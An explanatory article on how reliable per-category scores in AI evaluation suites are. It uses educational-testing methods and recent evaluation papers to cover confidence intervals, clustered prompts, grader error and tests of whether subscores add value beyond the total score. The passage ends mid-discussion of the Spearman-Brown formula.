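# Reliability of per-category subscores in AI evaluation suites

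## What a category score is and why small ones are unreliable

An AI evaluation suite is a fixed collection of questions, prompts or tasks that researchers use to measure what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers and outside testers use these suites to compare models and to help decide whether a new one is ready for release. A suite normally produces a total score and a score for each category, such as accuracy in chemistry or the rate of harmful responses to prompts about fraud. Readers treat the category scores as a profile of the model's strengths and weaknesses.

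A suite with several hundred prompts can give a fairly precise total score and still have only ten or twenty prompts in each category, so few that the category scores vary a good deal by chance. Exam boards have had the same problem for decades with tests that report a mark for each subject area, and many of the methods for handling it come from educational testing and survey statistics.

### A running example and the basic terms

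Suppose a developer tests one model on twelve hazard categories with 20 prompts in each, and a grader marks every response as harmful or not. Of the 240 responses, 24 (10%) are harmful. One category has 5 harmful responses in 20 (25%), while the other eleven together have 19 in 220 (8.6%). The developer wants to know whether the model is particularly weak in that one category or whether its higher rate is due to chance.

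An *item* is one question, prompt or task that the grader scores, so each prompt here is an item. A *category score*, called a subscore in educational testing, is the average result on the items in one category. In the example, the score for the high category is 25%. The *total score* is the average over all items. Here it equals the average of the twelve category scores because the categories are the same size. When sizes differ, the two averages can differ, so a suite has to state which one it reports.

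The developer wants to know the *true category score*, which is the average the model would get over all the items the category stands for. For a fraud category, that would be every request for help with fraud that a user might plausibly send. Nobody can observe this number. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmark articles, also describes a benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger conceptual set. It found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling even in part, while 12.3% relied entirely on whatever items were easy to get and another 27.0% did so in part. The usual formulas for chance error assume something close to a random draw. If the 20 fraud prompts all came from one old dataset, their average may differ from the true score by an amount that these formulas don't measure.

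A *raw score* is the category score computed only from that category's items (statisticians call it a direct estimate). An *adjusted score* is an estimate of the true category score that also uses other information, such as the model's results in other categories or the results of other models. The most common adjustment is *shrinkage*, which moves a raw score toward a more stable value, and moves noisier scores further. Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, give an example from a test for prospective schoolteachers. A hypothetical examinee scores 12 of 30 points in mathematics, where the average is 19.4, and shrinkage puts her estimated true score at 13.1. The adjustment is small because the mathematics score on that test is fairly reliable.

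### How much a small category moves by chance

Suppose the model in the running example has a true rate of 10% in every category, and that the prompts are independent draws. Any given category then has a 4.3% chance of showing 5 or more harmful responses in 20. With twelve categories, the chance that at least one gets that high is about 41%. On average, one or two categories would show no harmful responses. A table that runs from 0% to 25% is therefore an ordinary result for a model whose true rate is the same in every category, although most readers would see a clear pattern of strengths and weaknesses in it.

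The 25% is still informative. A result of exactly 5 in 20 is about six times as likely if the true rate is 25% as if it is 10%. But the developer focused on this category after seeing that its rate was the highest of twelve, and the highest of twelve noisy rates tends to be one that chance has raised.

The size of the noise depends on the number of items through a square root. For a true rate of 10%, the raw score from 20 prompts has a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points around the true value, against 1.9 points for a total from 240 prompts. Halving the noise takes four times as many items. (How to turn such figures into intervals, which is awkward for small counts, is the subject of the next section.)

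Scores vary with the model's responses as well as the choice of items. Many models respond with some randomness, so the same prompt may get a refusal today and an answer tomorrow. The grader also makes mistakes, and in a category of 20 items a single wrong grade shifts the score by 5 points.

*Reliability* puts the noise in proportion to the differences that an evaluator hopes to see. It is the share of the variance in observed scores, across a stated set of models, that comes from true differences:

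reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of noise)

A reliability of 1 means the observed differences between models are all real, and 0 means they are all noise. The table below shows the reliability for a category in which the models' true harmful-response rates average 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

| Items in the category | Standard deviation of the noise at a true rate of 10% (points) | Reliability |
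|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 4.2 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.74 |
| 200 | 2.1 | 0.85 |

With 20 items, nearly two thirds of the variance between these models' scores would be noise. Reliability also depends on which models are compared, which is why the definition includes the words "across a stated set of models". If the true rates had a standard deviation of 15 points instead of 5, the same 20 items would give a reliability of about 0.87. A category can therefore separate a careless model from a cautious one quite well but be nearly useless for ranking five cautious ones. This makes a benchmark's reliability figure hard to interpret unless the models used to calculate it are named.

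Results from real tests also show that reliability depends on more than the number of items. The teachers' test has four categories of 30 items each, and Sinharay and colleagues report reliabilities of .71, .85, .67 and .72 for the categories and .91 for the total. They contrast this with a personality inventory whose 30 subscores have a mean reliability of .75 with only eight items each. They explain that a trait such as anxiety is narrow, so answers to eight questions about it tend to agree, whereas "mathematics" covers algebra, geometry and reading charts and needs many more items to produce a reliable score.

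Hazard categories seem to be collections of different things, like mathematics, rather than single traits, like anxiety. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a safety benchmark that takes its risk categories from regulations and policies, reports refusal rates for 45 categories and for finer ones within them. Models refused requests in the hate-speech category most consistently, but refusal rates still varied widely among its finer categories. In the category for suicide and self-injury, models generally refused requests about cutting less often than requests about suicide or eating disorders. Reporting only the broad category hides that difference, while reporting the finer categories leaves fewer items behind each score unless someone writes more.

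### How thin the categories are

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models refuse unsafe requests. Its 440 base prompts are split evenly across 44 categories to give every hazard equal coverage, which leaves only ten prompts per category. The ten earlier datasets it drew on leaned heavily toward topics such as fraud and sexual content, and had about a third as much on self-harm. After pooling and cleaning those datasets, the researchers found too few prompts in many categories, so they wrote new ones until each category had ten.

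With one response to each of ten prompts, a category score can take only eleven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Xie and colleagues tested 56 models of the time and noted that in 41 of the 44 categories at least one model refused every prompt. But a model that would truly comply with one request in five has an 11% chance of refusing all ten, so about six of 56 such models would score zero. A zero from ten prompts is therefore weak evidence that the true rate is near zero, which is what a developer would like to claim for severe hazards.

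Ten items are enough to detect a very large difference between models. Most of the models complied with requests for legal advice, but Gemini 1.5 Flash refused all ten. A model with a true compliance rate of 80% would refuse all ten about once in ten million tries, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Ten items are too few to reliably detect differences of 10 or 20 points, which are the ones evaluators usually argue about.

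Rewording a category's items does not produce new independent items. The same benchmark includes 20 variations on every prompt (slang, misspellings, other languages, persuasive framing and so on), which adds 8,800 prompts, or 200 per category. These help show whether a model still refuses when the wording changes, but they are all versions of the same ten requests. If those ten happen to be easy to refuse, the rewordings have the same problem, and an evaluator who counts them as 200 independent items will report far too little uncertainty. Averaging over models does not help either, because an average over 56 models rests on 560 responses per category to the same ten requests.

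Some educational tests have based subscores on even fewer items. Sinharay and colleagues cite a state score report with seven subscores of five items each. They attribute such cases to retrofitting, in which a testing programme takes an exam designed to measure one overall skill and later divides it into subscores because clients ask for more detail.

### How common category scores are

Bean and colleagues had expert reviewers answer a fixed list of questions about each of 445 benchmark articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences up to 2024. Each article normally introduces one benchmark. One question was whether the article gives scores for any subset of its task. The reviewers recorded 363 yes answers and 91 no answers, which is nine more answers than there are articles. The review does not explain the surplus, but it makes little difference, since 363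 is 80% of the 454 answers and 82% of the 445 articles.

The figure is also uncertain for other reasons. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 articles and agreed on this question only 70.7% of the time. The review's dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, has at least one visible error. The entry for BABILong, a test of reasoning over long documents, has "No" under subset scores, next to a list of subsets. The question also covered more than subject or hazard categories. Its example was scores by difficulty, and the entries include breakdowns by text length and data source. So about four in five benchmarks publish some kind of subset score, but the share that publish scores by subject or hazard must be lower.

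Only 16.0% of the reviewed benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even if all of those also reported subset scores, nearly two thirds of the reviewed benchmarks would still have reported subset scores without either.

### One model or many

Evaluators meet category scores in two settings, and the methods for one do not carry over directly to the other.

Some evaluations produce a table of scores for many models by category, such as Xie and colleagues' table of 56 models and 44 categories. An evaluator can estimate each category's reliability from such a table by comparing the spread of scores across models with the expected noise, and can also see which categories rise and fall together. Educational testing almost always has this kind of data, with hundreds or thousands of examinees in place of models. A table of models provides less information than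 its row count suggests, because models from the same family are hardly independent, and the 56 models include several such groups. Successive versions can still differ sharply. The second generation of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 12% of the prompts, and the third complied with 35%.

In other cases there is one model and a single row of scores. Developers are usually in this position when they write a system card, the document that describes a model's tests at release, and so is the developer in the running example. Without other models, the developer can't estimate reliability across models, but can estimate how much the twelve true rates differ from one another by comparing the variation in the twelve raw scores with the variation expected from noise alone.

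Shrinkage can raise or lower the same score, depending on which other results are available. If only one model has been tested, the natural stable value to shrink toward is that model's own average, so its score of 25% (5 in 20) would move down toward 10%. If fifty other models have also been tested and average 40% in this category because its prompts are hard to refuse, shrinking toward the category's average would move the 25% up.

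### What the evaluator wants from the score

Whether to adjust a category's score depends on how it will be used. A developer who wants an accurate rate, for example to forecast how many harmful responses users will see, should prefer the estimate with the smallest expected error, even if it draws on other categories. Someone deciding where to focus the next month of safety training needs to rank the categories, so the exact rates matter less than whether the category at 5 in 20 is really worse than one at 4 in 20. In the example, the two differ by only one response, which is very weak evidence of a real difference.

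Comparing two models is harder than scoring one, because both scores contain sampling error. If two models each have a true rate of 10% and their errors are independent, the difference between their scores on 20 prompts has a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points. Giving both models the same prompts usually reduces that spread, because a hard prompt tends to be hard for both.

The last use is checking a score against a threshold. Suppose the developer requires every hazard category to score 20% or lower. The raw score of 25% fails, but an adjusted score halfway between 25% and the model's average of 10% would be 17.5%, which passes. The adjusted score may well be the better estimate of the true rate, but if the true rate is above 20%, the adjustment hides a violation that the rule was meant to catch.

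## How uncertain a raw category score is

The developer in the running example has a score of 25% (5 of 20), which breaks the 20% limit, and needs to know how far it could be from the true rate before acting on it. An ordinary standard error covers the variation from the choice of prompts and the model's own randomness, but it needs a correction when some prompts are near copies of each other. Mistakes by the grader can also move the score, and addressing them requires human labels because adding prompts doesn't remove them.

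### The choice of items

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, treats the items in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger population that nobody sees. The *standard error* estimates how much the score would vary from one such draw to another. When every item scores 0 or 1, it is

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the observed rate and n is the number of items. For 5 of 20 this gives √(0.25 × 0.75 / 20), or 9.7 percentage points. A true rate of 10% would give 6.7 points, but the developer doesn't know the true rate and has to put the observed one into the formula. This causes trouble at small counts, as the intervals below show.

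If items can earn partial credit, the sample variance of the item scores replaces p(1 − p). Miller notes that the technical report for Meta's Llama 3 models used the 0-or-1 formula for partial-credit scores too, which tends to make the error bars too wide.

The choice of items matters when the score is supposed to describe fraud requests in general, but not when a developer only wants to know whether a new version does better on these exact 20 prompts.

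### Repeated runs

To allow for the model's own randomness, Miller splits each item's score into the average the model would get on that item over endless runs and a random part that changes from run to run. With K runs per item, the variance of the category score is

variance = (V_items + V_runs / K) / n

V_items is the variance between the items' long-run averages, and V_runs is the average variance between responses to the same item. For 0-or-1 scores, V_items and V_runs add up to p(1 − p), so the simple standard error from a single run already includes the model's randomness. Extra runs reduce only the uncertainty that comes from V_runs.

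How much repeated runs help depends on the category. If the model always complies with the same two prompts out of 20 and always refuses the rest, repeating the test adds no information. If every prompt has a 10% chance of a harmful response, running each prompt five times is as informative as running five times as many prompts once. If the variance splits evenly between differences among prompts and randomness across runs, five runs per prompt would lower the score's standard deviation from 6.7 points to 5.2, and no number of runs could bring it below 4.7. An evaluator who treated the 100 responses as 100 separate items would get 3.0 points, which is far too low. The correct procedure is to average the runs for each prompt and calculate the standard error from the 20 averages.

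Miller advises against removing the randomness by setting the model's temperature (the setting that controls how random its output is) to zero. In his example, the model's chance of getting an item right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, each item becomes a certain success or a certain failure, and V_items triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for one run stays the same, but extra runs can no longer reduce it. The test also measures the model at a setting its users may never encounter.

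Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, audited 628 papers and found that only 17% (by human coding) or 20% (by automated coding) stated whether the evaluation had run more than once. Repeats can also fail without anyone noticing. When Anand sent the same responses to language-model graders several times, 99.8% of the repeats initially came back identical because the service relaying the requests had stored the earlier answers. An evaluator who sees no variation between runs should check for stored answers before concluding that the model is consistent.

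### Near-duplicate prompts

Suppose the developer wrote the 20 prompts as five scenarios with four wordings each. As with SORRY-Bench's rewordings, the 20 results then contain less information than 20 unrelated prompts would. Statisticians call such groups *clusters*. Miller's clustered standard error adds a term for items that share one:

clustered standard error = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) )

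SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the category score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different items i and j in the same cluster. If a model tends to get the items in a cluster right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 for Anthropic's models. On MGSM, which has the same maths questions in ten languages, it nearly doubled.

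The formula needs many clusters, and a small category seldom has them. If the five harmful responses come from all four wordings of one scenario and one wording of another, the clustered standard error is about 17 points instead of 9.7. If each scenario instead produces exactly one harmful response, the formula gives a standard error of almost zero, which is clearly too low.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on real results. One test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems built from templates by changing names and numbers. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was equally wide in both cases, and with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, a common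 way of allowing for clusters, raised that to 85%. The same method did much worse on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks from 12 software repositories. Its intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with 40 tasks from two repositories, and never with 40 tasks from one.

What worked better was to estimate the similarity within clusters from other data. The usual measure is the *intraclass correlation* ρ, which is 0 if items in a cluster are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always agree. With m items per cluster, the variance grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

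design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

When Qiu widened the ordinary intervals by the square root of this factor, they contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time on the concentrated maths sets and 94% to 95% of the time on the coding tasks. The correction worked for accuracy on a single attempt but not for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where the intervals contained the true value as little as 76% of the time. This limitation matters for safety tests that count a prompt as failed if any of several attempts succeeds.

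The estimate of ρ for the maths templates was 0.74. If ρ were the same for rewordings of a harmful request, the developer's 20 prompts would be worth about six independent ones, and the 200 rewordings per category in SORRY-Bench, which come from ten requests, would be worth about 13. But 0.74 is not a reliable guide for safety evaluations, since the median for the coding repositories was only about 0.03. A developer who has tested earlier models on the same prompts can estimate ρ from those results, although it differs from model to model.

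### Grader error

A grader's mistakes do more than add noise, because they usually lean one way. Suppose the grader catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The expected score is then

observed rate = 0.90 × true rate + 0.05 × (1 − true rate)

A true rate of 10% is measured as 13.5%, and a true rate of 1% is measured as 5.9%, most of which is false alarms. More prompts would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. If the developer knew the two error rates exactly, they could solve the equation for the true rate. In practice, the error rates can differ between hazards and between models, so the developer has to estimate them from human-graded responses.

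Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tests a way of combining human labels with a language model's grades, called prediction-powered inference. In its basic form, it takes the grader's average over all responses and adds the average difference between human and grader on a random sample that people have labelled. The gain depends on the squared correlation ρ² between human and grader scores (a different quantity from the ρ for clusters):

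effective labels = labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − labels / total))

If people label 60 of the 240 responses and ρ² is 0.6, the estimate is about as precise as one from 109 human labels. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per condition and treats 15 as the minimum. A category with 20 responses is therefore too small to gain much from the method, and having people grade all 20 is simpler.

This is still necessary when the grader agrees closely with people, because a grader can agree with them on most responses and still make its few mistakes mainly in one model's favour. In one setting of Arawjo's simulations with biased graders, the false-positive rate was about 37%, where a sound test would give 5%, even though agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

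### Why the usual interval fails for small counts

The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution. With 20 items and a low rate, the distribution is lopsided, with most of the likely counts near zero. The standard error also depends on the observed rate, so a score that is low by chance produces a narrow interval. At 0 of 20 the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never misbehaves.

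The *Wilson interval* avoids this by turning the question around. It keeps every candidate true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, and it calculates each standard error from the candidate rate. Solving for the two ends gives

( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Harmful responses | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
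| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 1 of 20 | −5% to 15% | 1% to 24% |
| 2 of 20 | −3% to 23% | 3% to 30% |
| 5 of 20 | 6% to 44% | 11% to 47% |
| 24 of 240 | 6% to 14% | 7% to 14% |

The developer's 25% is compatible with true rates from about 11% to 47%. The choice of method hardly matters for the total of 240 responses.

When a category produces no harmful responses, the developer mainly wants an upper limit on the true harmful-response rate. The exact one-sided 95% bound is the true rate at which such a result would happen only 5% of the time. For 20 prompts, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%, and for 10 prompts it is 26%. Getting it below 1% takes 299 prompts with no harmful responses.

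Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates evenly from 0 to 1, generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), and measured *coverage*, the share of intervals that contained the true rate. Even with 100 items, the usual 95% intervals had a coverage of only 92.5%, and coverage was worse in smaller datasets. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed items thousands of times, also fell short. Wilson intervals did well, and so did simple Bayesian intervals that start by treating all true rates as equally likely. For a score of 5 out of 20, the Bayesian interval is also about 11% to 47%. The exact Clopper-Pearson interval never falls below its stated coverage, but it is wider than necessary.

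Safety categories are harder than this simulation because their rates are near zero instead of spread from 0 to 1. With 20 independent prompts and a true rate of 10%, the usual 95% interval contains the true rate about 88% of the time. At a true rate of 5%, this drops to 64%, because more than a third of such tests produce no harmful responses, which gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval's coverage is about 96% and 92% in the same two cases, so it also falls short of 95% in the second.

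Miller recommends the usual interval, based on the normal approximation, for evaluations with a large number of questions. In his worked example, detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000. Bowyer and colleagues accept this interval for benchmarks with thousands of items. Both papers recommend putting error bars on every score, allowing for clusters, and comparing models item by item. They disagree about evaluations with tens or hundreds of items, where Bowyer and colleagues reject the usual interval. They argue that nobody can say in advance how many items are enough for the normal approximation, and that the better methods are just as easy to run.

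For category scores, their argument is the stronger one. They point out that the normal approximation depends on the number of items in each category, so a large benchmark does not justify using it for small categories. Clustered items remain a problem for both papers. In simulations of small datasets with clustered items, only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage, while the ordinary and clustered normal intervals did not.

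Arawjo ran a broader set of simulations for evaluations with 15 to 100 items and built the results into a software package, evalstats, which uses the Wilson interval for a single score made up of 0-or-1 results. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items, and the package reports no statistics below 15. He describes that cutoff as only loosely based on the simulations, so it is a convention rather than a mathematical limit. SORRY-Bench's categories of ten prompts fall below it, but an evaluator can still report the raw count for each category with an exact interval, which will be wide.

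### Looking at many categories at once

An interval of 11% to 47% lies entirely above 10%, so it may look as though the category is worse than the model's average. But the developer picked it as the highest of twelve. The earlier figure of 41%, for the chance that at least one of twelve categories with a true rate of 10% gets that high, follows from the 4.3% chance for each:

1 − (1 − 0.043)¹² ≈ 41%

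With 44 categories of the same size, it would be about 86%. Evaluators who pick out the worst category in a long table will therefore nearly always find an alarming-looking score.

To keep the chance of a false alarm across all twelve categories below 5%, the developer would have to ignore any category with fewer than 7 harmful responses in 20 (35%). This makes the test very weak, because a category with a true rate of 25% would reach 7 or more only about 21% of the time. Applying the same correction, called the Šidák correction, to intervals sets each of the twelve at about 99.6% confidence so that together they have 95%. The Wilson interval for 5 of 20 then runs from 8% to 57%.

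Arawjo demonstrates the same trade-off with real data. He scored eight versions of an instruction for sorting customer support tickets on 120 tickets, then repeatedly drew 20 of those tickets to simulate a small test. Picking the highest-scoring version gave a suboptimal choice 43% of the time. Using corrected intervals for all 28 pairs of versions almost never led to an error with 20 tickets, but it ruled out the worst version in only 3% of draws. With 80 tickets, it ruled out the worst version in 97% of draws.

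The developer can avoid most of this drawback by writing new prompts for the suspicious category and scoring them separately. The new score needs no correction for the twelve categories examined earlier, because the developer chose this category before seeing the new score.

### What cancels when two models answer the same items

Suppose the 20 fraud prompts happen to be easier to refuse than fraud requests in general, so that the developer's estimate of any model's fraud rate is about 4 points too low. If two models answer the same prompts, both estimates are too low by about the same amount, so the difference between them is still about right.

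The cancellation is only partial, since models don't find exactly the same prompts hard. For two models with scores A and B on the same items, Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

SE(A − B) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B )

where r is the correlation between the two models' item scores. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular evaluations. For two models with a true rate of 10%, sharing the 20 prompts would lower the standard deviation of the difference from the 9.5 points given earlier to 7.9 points at a correlation of 0.3 and 5.2 points at 0.7.

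Paired comparisons with small counts also need a better interval. Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price interval, which adds one to the number of prompts where only the first model failed and one to the number where only the second did, then applies a normal-approximation formula. In his simulations it did better in the worst cases than the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues propose for paired data. Suppose two models answer the same 20 prompts. The first gives 5 harmful responses and the second gives one, on a prompt where the first also failed. The difference is 20 points, but the interval runs from about −2 to 39, so even with shared prompts the developer can't rule out that the models are equally safe.

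*Generalizability theory*, a framework from educational testing, separates the errors that matter for comparing models from those that matter for a model's rate. *Relative error* is the error in a model's standing compared with other models on the same items and graders. Anand writes its variance as

relative error = V(model × item) / items + V(model × grader) / graders + V(model × item × grader) / (items × graders) + V(residual) / (items × graders × runs)

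Each V is a variance, and each divisor is the number of items, graders or runs. V(model × item) is large if some prompts are hard for one model and easy for another, and V(model × grader) is large if some graders favour particular models. *Absolute error* is the error in the rate itself. It includes everything above and adds the errors that all models share:

absolute error = relative error + V(item) / items + V(grader) / graders + V(item × grader) / (items × graders)

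V(item) reflects how much the prompts differ in difficulty for all models, and V(grader) reflects how much the graders differ in strictness. These errors cancel when models are compared with each other, but they remain in each model's own rate.

Adding items does not reduce the model × grader term, because the formulas divide it only by the number of graders. Anand estimated this term from 350,000 grades that nine language models gave on a scale from 0 to 5. With 30 items and one grader, the smallest detectable difference between two systems ranged from 0.58 to 1.24 points across four sets of items. With infinitely many items, it would still have been 0.40 to 1.09 points. These figures may not apply when graders only decide whether an answer is harmful. The term almost disappeared when the graders chose the better of two answers instead of giving points, but they then tended to prefer whichever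 answer came first.

Comparing two categories of the same model, such as fraud and self-harm, gets no benefit from shared items because the prompts are different. Part of the gap between the two scores may only mean that one set is harder. Shared items also don't help in checking a model against the developer's 20% limit, which applies to an absolute rate. With 20 prompts, the exact 95% upper bound falls below 20% only if the model gives no harmful responses, since a single one puts it at 21.6%. A model with a true rate of 10%, well within the limit, would give no harmful responses only about 12% of the time.

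## Does a category score add anything to the total score?

A reader can estimate a model's category scores from its total score. Models that give many harmful responses overall tend to give many on fraud too, and a total from 240 prompts is much less noisy than a fraud score from 20. The total can therefore be a better guide to a model's true fraud rate than the fraud score is. When it is, publishing the fraud score on its own mostly adds noise.

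### Haberman's test

Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed estimating the true category score twice, once from the category score alone and once from the total score alone. The category score has *added value* if the first estimate has the smaller mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between an estimate and the true value.

The two estimates can be far apart. In Sinharay and colleagues' example, one examinee's mathematics score gave an estimate of 13.1 points. Her total score alone would give an estimate of 18.3, because her total of 75 was close to the average of 78.6. Haberman's test shows which method is more accurate on average across all examinees, but not which is more accurate for her.

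To put both estimates on one scale, Haberman compares them with a baseline. If an evaluator knew nothing about a model except the group it belongs to, the best guess at its true category score would be the group average, and the mean squared error of that guess is the variance of the true scores. The *proportional reduction in mean squared error* (PRMSE) is the share of this error that a predictor removes:

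PRMSE = 1 − mean squared error of the predictor / variance of the true category scores

A PRMSE of 0 means the predictor is no better than the group average, and 1 means it is perfect. The PRMSE of the best linear prediction from an observed score equals the squared correlation between that score and the true category score.

Let s be the observed category score and x the observed total, with s_true and x_true as their true values. The noise in s is unrelated to s_true, so the covariance of s and s_true is just the variance of s_true. This gives

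PRMSE of the category score = Cov(s, s_true)² / (Var(s) × Var(s_true)) = Var(s_true) / Var(s)

which is the reliability of the category score. The noise in the total is also unrelated to s_true, so

PRMSE of the total = Cov(x_true, s_true)² / (Var(x) × Var(s_true)) = (correlation of x_true and s_true)² × reliability of the total

A category score has added value if its reliability is higher than this product. The total score is usually more reliable than the category score, but its reliability helps less when the category score follows the total less closely.

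An evaluator can work out a category's covariance with the true total even though true scores can't be observed. If the noise in one category is unrelated to the noise in another, the covariance between their observed scores equals the covariance between their true scores. A category's covariance with the true total is then the sum of its covariances with the other categories plus its own true variance, which is its observed variance times its reliability.

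Sinharay and colleagues work through a fifth-grade exam with 55 items on the meaning of words and phrases and 18 on comprehension. The comprehension score has a reliability of .59 and a true variance of 2.48. Its covariance with the word score is 8.86, so its covariance with the true total is 11.34. The true total has a variance of 57.55 and the total's reliability is .87. The PRMSE of the total is therefore

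11.34² / (2.48 × 57.55) × .87 = .78

This is well above .59, so the comprehension score has no added value. Neither does the word score, at .85 against .87, even though it has 55 items. On the teachers' exam from the first section, the four category scores have reliabilities of .71, .85, .67 and .72, against .72, .76, .74 and .79 for the total. Only the second, mathematics, has added value.

Some of these margins are small enough to be due to chance. *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) shows how to use standard statistical tests to check whether a category score has added value.

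### Brennan's index and the value-added ratio

Brennan (2011), in *Utility Indexes for Decisions about Subscores*, reaches the same decisions without Haberman's regression estimates, which he considers problematic for individual examinees because they are biased toward the mean. His *utility index* U is the squared correlation between the total and the true category score, so it is algebraically the same as the PRMSE of the total. He writes it in terms that an evaluator can estimate directly:

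U = (Cov(s, x) − noise variance of s)² / (reliability of s × Var(s) × Var(x))

The subtraction is necessary because the total contains the category's own items, so the two scores share some noise.

His more useful addition is *relative utility*, which turns the comparison into a number of items. With r as the reliability of the category score,

relative utility = ( U / (1 − U) ) / ( r / (1 − r) )

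A relative utility above 1 means that the total score measures the category's skill better than the category score does, and the value is how many times as many items the category would need to match the total. On the pre-2005 SAT, the American college admissions exam, the analogies score came from 19 items and had a reliability of .74. The verbal total had a U of .87 for the same ability, which gives a relative utility of 2.35. The exam would have needed about 45 analogies to measure skill at analogies as well as the whole verbal section did. The verbal score had a relative utility of .56 against the combined verbal and mathematics score, so reporting verbal and mathematics separately was justified.

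Brennan also gives a shortcut for a total made of two parts with equal reliabilities and equal standard deviations. If ρ is the correlation between the true scores on the two parts, a part passes when

reliability ≥ 1 − (1 − ρ²) / (2ρ)

A reliability of .25 is enough when the correlation is .5. The required reliability rises to .78 when the correlation is .8, and to .95 when the correlation is .95.

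Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, divide the category score's reliability by the PRMSE of the total and call the result the *value-added ratio*. A ratio above 1 passes. They also fitted an equation to simulated exams that predicts the ratio from two numbers:

value-added ratio ≈ 1.15 + 0.51 × r − 0.67 × d

Here d is the *disattenuated correlation* between the category and the rest of the exam. Noise makes an observed correlation weaker than the true one, so an evaluator divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For a category with a reliability of .59 and a disattenuated correlation of .82, the equation gives .90, and the full calculation gives .87.

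Feinberg and Wainer report that the equation led to the same decision as Haberman's test for all 12 category scores on two exams. The agreement depends partly on rounding. When calculated from their published inputs, the full ratios for two of the scores are 1.05 and 1.03, which pass, but the equation gives .99 and .98, which fail. The equation works well for planning a suite, but an evaluator with a result near 1 should do the full calculation.

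### How often category scores pass on exams

In *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, Sinharay (2010) applied Haberman's test to 25 exams in use. In 16 of them, no category score had added value, although several of those exams reported category scores. The other nine all averaged at least 24 items per category, but only some of their category scores had added value.

Sinharay also ran simulations, in which a category score added information to the total score only if it had roughly 20 items or more and the disattenuated correlation between categories was below about .85. The 55-item word score above has enough items, but it fails because its disattenuated correlation with comprehension is about .92.

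Many exams aim to measure one broad skill and only get category scores afterwards, so the survey doesn't show that abilities are rarely distinct. A trial version of a North Carolina computer skills exam had four category scores, and three of them added information beyond the total score. But AI suites often get their categories afterwards too, when researchers sort existing prompts under new headings.

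An experiment by Sinharay and colleagues shows the risk of basing decisions on categories with few items. They took the 30 mathematics and 30 science items from the teachers' exam, ranked them by difficulty and split them into three forms of about equal difficulty, each with ten items per subject. Every examinee had answered all the items, so the researchers could check a decision made on one form against the other two. The ten-item scores had reliabilities between .46 and .60.

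On the first form, 6,035 examinees, about the bottom quarter, scored 4 or lower in science, and a teacher might have sent them for extra lessons. Of these examinees, 34% scored above 4 on the second form and 49% did on the third.

Profiles of strengths and weaknesses were even less consistent across forms. Among 384 examinees who looked strong in mathematics (8 of 10) and weak in science (4 of 10) on the first form, 68% scored higher in mathematics than in science on each of the other forms. Part of that 68% is due to the higher average score in mathematics (6.5, compared with 5.7 in science). Among examinees with the opposite profile (5 in mathematics and 7 in science), only 49% and 50% scored higher in science on the other forms.

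The science score on the first form correlated .42 with the science score on the second and .50 with the second form's total. An examinee's total therefore predicted their science score on the other form better than their science score did. Each category had ten items, the same number as in each SORRY-Bench category.

### Reliability depends on the models in the table

The same calculations work for a table of AI models, but the result depends on which models are in it, because reliability does. Suppose a category has 50 items and the models average about 80% on it. The noise has a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points. If the table runs from small open models to the best commercial ones, their true scores might have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the reliability is

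15² / (15² + 5.7²) = .88

If the evaluator keeps only the frontier models and their true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the same 50 items have a reliability of .22.

The *Spearman-Brown formula* gives the reliability of a score after multiplying the number of comparable items by k:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

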